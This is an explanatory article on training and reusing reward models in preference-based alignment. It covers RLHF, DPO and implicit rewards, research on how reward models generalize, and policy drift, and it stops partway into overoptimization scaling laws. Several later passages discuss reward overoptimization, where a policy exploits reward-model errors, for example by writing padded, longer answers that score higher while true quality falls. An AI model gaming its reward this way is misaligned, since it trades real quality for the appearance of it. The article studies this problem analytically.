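# Reusing Reward Models in Preference-Based Alignment

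## What is a reward model, and in what ways can it be reused?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to an answer. It learns from comparisons in which people, or other AI systems, mark the better of two answers to the same question. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores agree with those marks as often as possible. Developers of AI assistants then use the scores to train a language model toward answers that people prefer. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

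The reward model is separate from the language model it helps train, so developers can still use it after training ends. They can use it to score answers that no person has compared, train a second language model, or pick the best of several drafts. They can also study it for flaws. How far its scores can be trusted depends a good deal on the use.

### From comparisons to scores

The language model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here an action is a whole answer, and the policy $\pi$ gives the answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. A *preference pair* is two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset in which a user asked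 who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source, and the user preferred that answer. Such comparisons are useful because there is rarely one correct answer for qualities such as tone or safety, and judging two answers is often easier than writing an ideal one.

The standard pipeline has three stages. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book gives rough dataset sizes for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established this pipeline. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the language model learns to imitate about 10,000 good answers, most of them written by people. Next, developers train a reward model on preference pairs, which for InstructGPT drew on 33,000 prompts. Last, in reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts, the policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer raises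 the probability of answers with high scores.

To turn comparisons into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. If $r(x,y)$ is the score, the predicted probability that a labeler prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

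Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the answer that the labeler chose and $y_r$ the one that the labeler rejected. If the chosen answer scores 1 point higher, the loss is about 0.31; if it scores 1 point lower, the loss is about 1.31. In practice developers take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs a single number, and usually train for one pass over the data, since further passes tend to overfit.

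The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and because both answers in a pair share a prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt would not change the fit either. A score of 4.2 therefore means nothing on its own, and a cutoff that works for one reward model can't be expected to work for another. These shifts don't affect the ranking of answers to one prompt, but they can distort comparisons of scores across prompts or reward models.

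The formula also assumes that all labelers share one scale of quality, but Liu and colleagues point out that labelers differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring these differences can bias the learned reward. A reused reward model carries over the preferences of the people who labeled its data.

### The objective of the training run

During reinforcement learning the policy could raise its score by drifting toward strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from a *reference policy*, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

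$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference policy's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy 10 nats from the reference receives a penalty of 1 point, so the move is worthwhile only if it raises the average score by more than 1 point.

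The best possible policy under this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and one scores a point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring answer about 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is about 22,000. A small $\beta$ thus makes the policy choose the higher-scoring answer almost every time, even when the scores differ only modestly, which is a problem if the difference is an error rather than a real difference in quality. The main danger is overoptimization, the stage at which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. The same formula is the starting point of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

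### Scalar scorers, judges and rubrics

The reward model described so far is a scalar scorer: one answer in, one number out. Language models can now do the same job in other ways. An *LLM judge* is a general language model that a developer prompts with grading instructions, a question and one or more answers, and that returns a score or a verdict, often with an explanation. The developer can also give the judge a *rubric*, a written list of criteria to check one by one. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), a method in which one model writes the rubric and another applies it, computes the score as

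$$s(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $a_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer that meets only the two heaviest criteria scores 5/6, or about 0.83.

Researchers disagree about which form is more accurate. The RLHF Book reports that judges tend to do worse than trained scorers on reward model benchmarks, while *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes judges that write out critiques and reasoning as more accurate and easier to interpret. The book's remark may be out of date, because its examples of such judges are from 2023 and 2024, before developers began training them with the methods behind reasoning models. But the more favorable view comes from researchers who build these judges. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) cites earlier benchmark work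 that found scalar scorers to be brittle proxies for the quality of the policies they train.

Rubrics can also fail on unfamiliar answers. Developers often generate a rubric by asking a language model what separates a preferred answer from a rejected one, and *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) warns that criteria drawn from particular answers may generalize poorly to others. Its own system instead writes the rubric from the instruction alone. The paper also notes that reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, which a judge that only compares answers doesn't directly provide.

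In practice the forms overlap. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains the judge before using it on a policy. Several frontier models grade sample answers against a rubric, and the judge earns reward for matching their median grade on each criterion. *Judging the Judges* (2026) puts several judges inside the training loop and uses their disagreement as part of the training signal.

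Some tasks need no learned score at all. A program can compare the final answer to a math problem with the known solution, or run tests on a piece of code, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such checks directly. This method now takes up much of the effort that once went into RLHF. Tülu 3, an open training recipe of 2024, used about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers, according to the RLHF Book. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released soon afterward, put large-scale training on checkable problems at the center and brought in preference reward models only in its final stage, alongside the automatic checks. Automatic checks have limits, though. As *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) notes, they work only where a rule can settle correctness, and they sometimes reject correct answers.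 Learned rewards remain in use for everything else, such as advice, tone and open-ended writing. (Some learned scorers also train on labels of "correct" and "incorrect", for whole solutions or for single steps. They are close relatives of the preference-based reward model but don't learn from preference pairs.)

### Where the idea came from

The idea that a reward might be worth learning and keeping predates RLHF for language models. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* studied how to find the reward function behind an expert's behavior, assuming the expert acts optimally. They held that a reward function defines a task better than a policy does because it is more "succinct, robust, and transferable" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). For example, a policy that copies a driver's steering on a dry road may fail on ice. Her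 goals (to arrive, stay in lane and hit nothing) still apply there, so a new policy can learn to drive on ice from a description of them.

Many reward functions can fit the same behavior. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every way of driving optimal, so it fits any driver. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies conditions under which a learned reward transfers. Demonstrations from at least two experts, in environments whose dynamics differ enough, suffice for transfer to any new dynamics. With a single expert, transfer is guaranteed only for small changes in dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same problem by letting the learner choose the environments in which the expert performs. Ng and Russell's claim that rewards transfer is therefore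 best read as conditional on having data varied enough to rule out the wrong rewards.

These theorems don't apply directly to language models. In ordinary RLHF, a prompt and an answer make up the entire episode, so there are no dynamics to change. The policy's answers change instead. The natural analogue of "sufficiently different environments" would be sufficiently different answers in the preference pairs, but the theorems don't establish this.

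Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had a more practical motive for using a reward model. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, which takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Having people rate all of it would be prohibitively expensive, so people instead compared pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per comparison. A reward model trained on these comparisons scored everything else the agents did. The agents got human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to teach behaviors such as a backflip.

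### What reuse saves, and what it can mean

Scoring answers with a reward model saves human labor. In a hypothetical but realistic case, a developer pays for 50,000 labeled pairs and then runs 10,000 training steps, with 512 answers scored in each. The reward model produces 5.12 million scores, or about 100 for every labeled pair. At a minute per judgment, people would spend about 830 hours labeling the pairs, compared with about 85,000 hours judging every scored answer.

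Each score still takes some computation, since the reward model has to process the whole answer. More importantly, the 5.12 million scores contain no human judgment beyond the original 50,000 labels. The model extrapolates from those labels, so the accuracy of its scores depends on how well the extrapolation holds for the answers being scored.

The most common way to reuse a reward model is to score answers with it at every step of one training run. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this as a form of semi-supervised learning in which the reward model learns from labeled behavior and the policy then keeps improving on unlabeled behavior. But the policy changes during training, so even within a single run the reward model may have to score kinds of answers it did not learn from.

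A developer can also reuse the reward model in another run, either to train the same policy further or to train a different one. A second run of the size above would bring the total to 10.24 million scores from the same 50,000 pairs. The new policy may be larger or come from another model family, and its answers may be quite unlike any the labelers compared.

Choosing among finished answers requires no training at all. In best-of-*n* sampling the policy produces, say, 16 answers to a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The policy itself stays as it was. (If the developer then fine-tunes the policy on the winning answers, a technique known as rejection sampling, the choice becomes a way of training.)

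Finally, the reward model can be audited. Kaufmann and colleagues list being able to evaluate it in isolation as one benefit of separating reward learning from policy training. An auditor might pad an answer with empty sentences to see whether its score goes up, or test the scores on preference pairs held out from training.

These uses differ greatly in how much they optimize for the reward model's scores. Reinforcement learning searches for high scores over thousands of updates, so it has many chances to find answers that the reward model overrates. Best-of-16 sampling chooses among only 16 answers from an unchanged policy, and an audit doesn't optimize anything. A reward model could therefore be good enough for one use but not another, and success in best-of-*n* sampling is weak evidence that a long training run will go well.

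The effects of reuse also depend on what the developer reuses. A *frozen reward model* is one whose weights don't change during use, so it keeps every error it has learned. A developer who keeps only the preference pairs can train a new reward model on them, perhaps starting from a stronger language model. This may remove errors due to the old network, but the new one still learns from the same labels on the same answers. A developer can also reuse just the recipe, keeping the labeling instructions and training procedure but collecting new comparisons. These comparisons cost money, but they cover the answers that the current policy produces.

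Reports of successful reuse often concern the data or the training method rather than the trained reward model. For example, the reward model in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 system kept learning during the run from a growing set of comparisons that included the agent's latest behavior. The three-stage pipeline for language models instead trains the reward model first and, in its simplest version, keeps it frozen throughout reinforcement learning. The 2017 results therefore provide only limited support for using a frozen reward model.

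## What does a separate reward model offer that direct preference training does not?

DPO trains no separate reward model, but developers can reuse the trained policy as one. Researchers therefore disagree about whether the policy or a separate reward model generalizes better to answers outside the training data, and about why training a separate reward model first should produce a better policy.

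### How DPO turns a policy into a scorer

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the KL-penalized objective and its optimal policy. With the normalizing constant written out, that policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

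$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless for a language model. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the score difference that the Bradley–Terry formula uses, and only probabilities that a language model can compute remain. The last step is to replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and insert the difference into the ordinary reward model loss:

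$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

again averaged over all pairs. At the start of training $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, both logarithms are zero, and the loss on every pair is about 0.69. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3. The difference is then 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance that a labeler prefers the chosen answer, and the loss is about 0.47. Falls of 10 and 15 would give exactly the same loss, because only the gap counts. A DPO run can therefore reduce its loss while making the preferred answers less likely.

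Each of the two terms in the loss is a score for one answer. This score is the *implicit reward model*:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The implicit reward $\hat r$ is high for answers that training has made more likely. Inserting $\hat r$ into the formula for the optimal policy gives back $\pi_\theta$. So, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves in a lemma, every policy is the optimum of the KL-penalized objective for its own implicit reward, provided that the reference policy gives some probability to every answer the policy can produce.

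A DPO-trained model can thus rank drafts or label new pairs, though less conveniently than an *explicit reward model*, the separately trained scorer described earlier. The developer has to keep both the policy and the reference policy and run each answer through both. The two scorers also reach their numbers differently. An explicit reward model applies one final layer to the network's internal representation of the whole answer. The implicit reward is a sum with one term for each token (a word or piece of a word, the unit in which language models read and write):

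$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Rafailov and colleagues left open how a DPO policy generalizes to unfamiliar inputs compared with a policy that learns from an explicit reward.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar answers

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison of explicit reward models with the implicit ones that direct preference training produces. They trained both kinds on the same preference pairs, starting from the same models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and measured how often each ranked the preferred answer higher. The explicit model was more accurate in only 52% of comparisons on held-out pairs from the training dataset, but in more than 90% on pairs from five other datasets. The gap on those datasets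 was modest, with the implicit model's accuracy 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

These other datasets differed from the training data in several ways at once, so Lin and colleagues tested two changes separately. To test a shift in prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To test a shift in responses, they kept the prompts but took the answers from another model and used GPT-4 to label them. The explicit reward model did better in both tests. The shift in responses more closely resembles reuse during a training run.

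Published models' scores also favor explicit reward models. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained Tülu 3 model averages 55.4, while an explicit reward model built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama base averages 64.7. However, the two models were trained on different data, so the difference can't be attributed to the type of scorer alone.

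In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated why implicit reward models perform worse than explicit ones. They trained both kinds with the same data, loss and base model, so that they differed only in how they computed the reward. They attribute the gap to implicit models relying more on the particular tokens in an answer, while explicit models rely more on its meaning.

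To see why, suppose that a labeler prefers "Yes, I agree" to "No, I disagree". After one training step on this pair, the explicit reward model's score for some new answer changes in proportion to

$$\big\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \big\rangle,$$

where each $h$ is the network's internal representation of a prompt and answer. Such representations tend to capture meaning, so "Absolutely, that's my view" should lie closer to the chosen answer than to the rejected one, and its score should rise. The implicit reward model can raise the score of an answer only by making its exact tokens more likely. Training makes "Yes" a more likely opening, and since the probabilities of all possible openings sum to 1, "Absolutely" may become less likely. The paraphrase then loses score even though it means the same thing.

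Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for answers one token long, with training restricted to the network's final layer, where each token has its own weights. The loss on a pair depends only on the weights of its two tokens, because everything else cancels when one implicit reward is subtracted from the other. Training therefore never changes the weights of a token missing from the data. Two such tokens start with equal implicit rewards and stay tied, so accuracy on them is 50%, the same as guessing. An explicit reward model can still rank them correctly if the internal representations separate good answers from bad ones.

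In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained the scorers to prefer agreement. Both kinds reached 100% accuracy on these answers. On paraphrases the explicit reward models stayed at 100%, while the implicit ones fell to about 2%. That is far worse than guessing, and means that they almost always ranked a reworded disagreement above a reworded agreement. With only eight distinct answers to learn from, this is close to a worst case. Results on ordinary datasets, averaged over six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, are less lopsided:

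| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Held-out math | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Math from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models did better when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed. But after training on chat, implicit ones were about 10 points more accurate on math and code. Razin and colleagues don't explain this result, which rules out any general claim that explicit reward models generalize better. Lin and colleagues would not have seen it because their other datasets were mostly chat, web questions and summaries. The two studies also got different results on held-out pairs from the training dataset. Lin and colleagues found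 a tie, while Razin and colleagues found a 10-point gap on chat. The base models and training settings differed, and it isn't clear from either paper which difference matters.

Razin and colleagues also tested three rival explanations. The best known is that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They rule this out by proving that it can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them. An implicit reward model can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while the policy's chance of producing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 148, so if the reference policy produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new policy may still produce one no more than about 148 times in a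 trillion.

They checked this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to verify but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The implicit reward model distinguished correct from incorrect routes on new networks with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, even though the implicit model's policy never produced a correct route.

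The other two possible explanations for the gap were that an implicit reward also depends on the network's representations of unfinished answers, and that it subtracts a reference term. Razin and colleagues tested the first by training explicit reward models on the representations at every token, and the second by training implicit reward models without the reference term. The gap remained in both cases.

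Explicit reward models also gave larger score gaps between the two answers in a pair than implicit ones did, relative to the overall spread of their scores (1.01 against 0.81 on held-out chat). Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that small differences in reward slow reinforcement learning, so an explicit reward model may be the better training signal even when the two are equally accurate.

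### The puzzle of the two-stage method

Most developers care more about the quality of the final policy than about ranking accuracy. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) describe a puzzle about why a separate reward model would improve the policy. A reward model adds no human judgment to the preference pairs, however many new answers it scores, and may lose some of the information in them. DPO uses the pairs directly, so it should do at least as well.

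Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, training a separate reward model has no advantage over direct training. If the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions, and optimization is exact, RLHF and direct training arrive at the same policy. When the objective includes a reference policy, the policy network must also be able to represent the ideal solution. The result holds for any number of preference pairs and any range of answers they cover.

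Their experiments gave a different result. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarize Reddit posts. They trained one policy with ordinary DPO and another with *online DPO*, in which they trained an explicit reward model on the same pairs, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and ran DPO with the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as new preference pairs. The optimizer, settings and number of training steps were the same, yet GPT-4o as judge consistently preferred the online version. Its win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant when they used fewer preference pairs. A round of online DPO even improved a policy already trained with ordinary DPO on the same labels.

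Swamy and colleagues then considered possible reasons. One is that answers from the current policy are valuable in themselves, but it is unclear how, since their labels come from a model trained on the old data. Another is that online methods keep the policy closer to the reference policy. That may contribute, but both methods here used the same regularization, and in earlier studies, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO closed only part of the gap.

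Swamy and colleagues also tested whether redundant samples make optimization easier, even though they add no new information. They added prompts until the online training set was almost three times as large, but the win rate barely changed. They also considered whether reward models benefit more than policies from varied data, but when they restricted the data to summaries from a single policy, a round of online DPO still improved on ordinary DPO.

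The evidence did support one hypothesis, that explicit reward models generalize better than implicit ones. Swamy and colleagues compared explicit reward models with implicit ones trained with and without the reference term. The explicit models were best at judging held-out pairs and at picking the best of several summaries. The implicit models without the reference term came second, and the standard DPO models, which include it, came last. All three types started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same pairs, so the ranking needed another explanation.

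Swamy and colleagues argue that a simple scorer is easier to learn than a good policy. In their maze example, a scorer only has to check that a finished route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction. If the preference pairs are enough to learn the simple scorer, reinforcement learning can work out the turns by itself, and it only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple scorer. DPO has to search among all possible policies using only the labeled pairs.

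An implicit reward model also scores answers, but it doesn't have this advantage. Because its score is a sum over tokens, each term has to reflect how good the rest of the answer is likely to be, given the token just chosen. In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called a Q-function. Learning a Q-function is as hard as learning the policy, since either can be computed directly from the other.

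If this is right, a reward model for summaries shouldn't need to be as large as the policy. Swamy and colleagues found that a much smaller one picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the size of the policy, and that a much larger one was not visibly better. The explanation also implies that online DPO should lose its advantage when a good policy is no harder to learn than a good scorer. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases.

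When Swamy and colleagues limited summaries to two words, the policy had little planning to learn, and online DPO gained about 1 percentage point at most. They then replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. A scorer for ROUGE-L would need the reference for every post, and a policy that had the references could simply output them. Online DPO brought no improvement in this setting, although an extra pass of ordinary DPO helped slightly, so there was still room to improve. They also expect the advantage to vanish with unlimited preference data, since enough comparisons would determine the right choice at every token.

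These failures occurred where predicted, so they are stronger evidence than another win would have been. But they come from one task and one family of small models. The reliance on exact tokens that Razin and colleagues describe would explain the ROUGE-L result equally well, since ROUGE-L rewards exact words. That reliance explains the two-word result less easily, because their own proof that implicit reward models fail on unseen tokens uses very short answers.

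The two groups also disagree about how much the difference between recognizing and producing good answers explains. Razin and colleagues accept that it may explain why RLHF yields better policies, but not why explicit reward models are more accurate. Swamy and colleagues use it to explain both. The Hamiltonian cycle results show that a scorer can learn to verify without learning to generate. They are less decisive against Swamy and colleagues, because their claim is about how many examples a model needs to learn something, and they studied natural language rather than a synthetic puzzle.

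### When direct training does as well or better

The proof that both routes lead to the same policy assumes models that can represent the ideal solution. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when they can't, still assuming unlimited preference data and exact optimization:

| Can represent the true reward or optimal policy? | Result |
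|---|---|
| Reward model and policy both can | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| Only the reward model can | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, sometimes better |
| Only the policy can | DPO does at least as well as RLHF, sometimes better |
| Neither can, but both express the same rewards | RLHF and DPO tie; online DPO can beat both |
| Neither can, and one is more expressive | Either method can win |

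The version of online DPO in this analysis gets true preference labels for the policy's new answers. A developer would have to pay for those labels, so this version's advantage over RLHF is weak evidence of how well online DPO would work with labels from a reward model.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example of how DPO can fail when the policy is limited. Three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, but the policy can make the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely, and vice versa. Suppose most of the preference pairs compare the first answer with the third. Labelers usually prefer the first, so DPO makes it more likely, and the second answer, which is the best, becomes less likely. An explicit reward model that can give each answer its own score would learn that the second is best, and training the same policy on those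 scores would make the second answer more likely.

It is unclear which row of the table describes practice. Reward models are often smaller than the policies they train, which might suggest that the reward model is more likely to fall short. InstructGPT, for example, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely to fall short, because it has to represent the Q-function, which is more complicated.

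They also show that a reward model can need far less data than DPO even when both the reward model and the policy are expressive enough. In their construction, an answer has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. Because of this sparsity, the reward model can be learned from on the order of $k \log d$ samples. In the policy, the probability of the first token also depends on what the second is likely to add to the reward, which involves all the features, so DPO needs on the order of $d$ samples. With 10,000 features of which 10 matter, and leaving constants aside, that is about 92 samples for the reward model and 10,000 for DPO.

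Real preferences may be messier than this analysis assumes. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) build on it in *DDO-RM* but caution that its sharpest results come from stylized constructions. Shi and colleagues tested a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters on between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs. The explicit reward model came out ahead as the number of pairs shrank, which agrees with the theory, but the test was far smaller in scale than current practice.

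DPO's clearest advantage is that it requires no separate reward model, no sampling during training and, according to Rafailov and colleagues, little tuning. In their experiments, it matched or beat RLHF at controlling sentiment and at summarization. The claim about tuning may be optimistic, since Swamy and colleagues tuned ordinary DPO extensively and got much better results than earlier papers had reported. Some earlier comparisons therefore probably underrated DPO. But as *GIFT* (2025) points out, DPO learns only from preference pairs, so it cannot use a rating of a single answer, whereas a reward model can give graded feedback on any prompt.

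Developers who want DPO to learn from new answers often bring back a reward model to label them. Lin and colleagues tested this on a 2-billion-parameter model, using its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. Ordinary DPO raised the win rate from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two further rounds on new answers raised it to 13.9% when an explicit reward model labeled them, and to 11.1% when the policy's own implicit reward did. The policy therefore improved by labeling its own answers, but gained only a little over a quarter as much as it did with the explicit reward model. With either labeler, nearly all of the gain came in the first of the two rounds.

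## Why do the scores become unreliable as the policy changes?

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, so the policy's answers become less like those the reward model learned from. This *policy drift* is a form of distribution shift, in which a model learns from one kind of input but has to make predictions about another.

A small example shows how a reward model can start out perfect and then fail. Suppose that an answer's true quality depends only on its length of $L$ words:

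$$q(L) = \begin{cases} L/50 & \text{if } L \le 150,\\ 6 - L/50 & \text{if } L > 150. \end{cases}$$

Quality rises to 3 at 150 words and then falls to 0 at 300 words, as padding replaces content. The original policy almost always writes 50 to 150 words, so every labeled pair lies in that range, and a reward model trained on the pairs learns the score $L/50$. This score fits the training data perfectly, and testing it on more pairs from the same policy would reveal no problem. But when both answers exceed 150 words, the model always scores the longer, worse one higher, and it gives a 300-word answer a 6 when the true quality is 0.

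The table follows a policy whose answers get longer during training, with lengths spread evenly over each range.

| Answer length | Average score | Average true quality | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–150 words | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 100–200 words | 3 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 150–250 words | 4 | 2 | 0% |
| 250–350 words | 6 | 0 | 0% |

The score rises at every step, while true quality improves a little and then collapses. Ranking accuracy is an earlier warning sign. When answers are 100 to 200 words long, the reward model ranks them no better than chance, even though average quality is still higher than at the start.

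Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe almost the same length example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They also report seeing optimized policies in other experiments write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

### Why more labels from the old policy may not help

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a general account of the problem. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy that wrote the labeled answers and $\pi_i$ the policy after some training. Reward model training looks for the parameters $\theta^\circ$ with the lowest expected loss on pairs from $\pi_1$. To train $\pi_i$ further, the developer would want the parameters $\theta^*$ with the lowest expected loss on pairs from $\pi_i$. By definition,

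$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta^*),$$

and the two sides are typically equal only at the first update, when $\pi_i$ is still $\pi_1$. More labels from $\pi_1$ bring the reward model closer to $\theta^\circ$, which is the wrong target.

Ackermann and colleagues assume that in general no choice of parameters reproduces the true reward exactly. If one did, it would be best for both policies, and the gap would disappear. Under their assumption, the reward model can only approximate human preferences, and the best approximation depends on which answers it has to score. Its errors carry over into the policy's updates, so a run may fail to reach the best policy even with unlimited labels and training.

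In the length example, suppose the reward model can only learn straight lines and the original policy occasionally writes longer answers. The best-fitting line rises for answers of 50 to 150 words, is flat for 100 to 200 words, and falls for 150 to 250 words. A million more pairs from the original policy would still produce a rising line, since nearly all the answers would be short.

A reward model that could bend its line at 150 words would learn the true curve from enough labeled answers longer than that. Without any such answers, it could not learn where to bend, because every curve that equals $L/50$ up to 150 words fits the data equally well. A more flexible reward model therefore helps only if the data cover the answers it will score.

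Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a limit on how much damage drift can do. Let $e$ be the difference between the reward model's score and the true reward, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[e]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[e^2]},$$

where "old" refers to the prompts and answers in the training data and "new" to those of the current policy. The $\chi^2$ divergence measures how unevenly the new distribution weights the old one: $1+\chi^2$ is the average, over old answers, of the squared ratio between their new and old probabilities.

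Suppose one kind of answer made up 1% of the old data and the new policy writes only that kind. The ratio is 100 for those answers and 0 for the rest, so $1+\chi^2 = 0.01 \times 100^2 = 100$ and the first factor is 10. A typical error of 0.1 on the old data could become an average error of 1, the full width of the scale. This worst case occurs if the reward model is completely wrong about that 1% and right about everything else.

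The bound requires the old data to cover everything the new policy writes. In the length example, the old data don't do this, so $\chi^2$ is infinite and the bound allows any error. Tang and colleagues also show that a shift in prompts contributes a second factor that multiplies the policy's. Using an old reward model with both new prompts and a new policy can therefore be much riskier than changing only one.

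### The overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization in the setting of InstructGPT. Human judgments of true quality would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's own reward model as a *gold reward model* in place of human judges. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and used the gold model to check whether the answers were improving.

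They plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Two formulas fitted the results, one for best-of-*n* sampling and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

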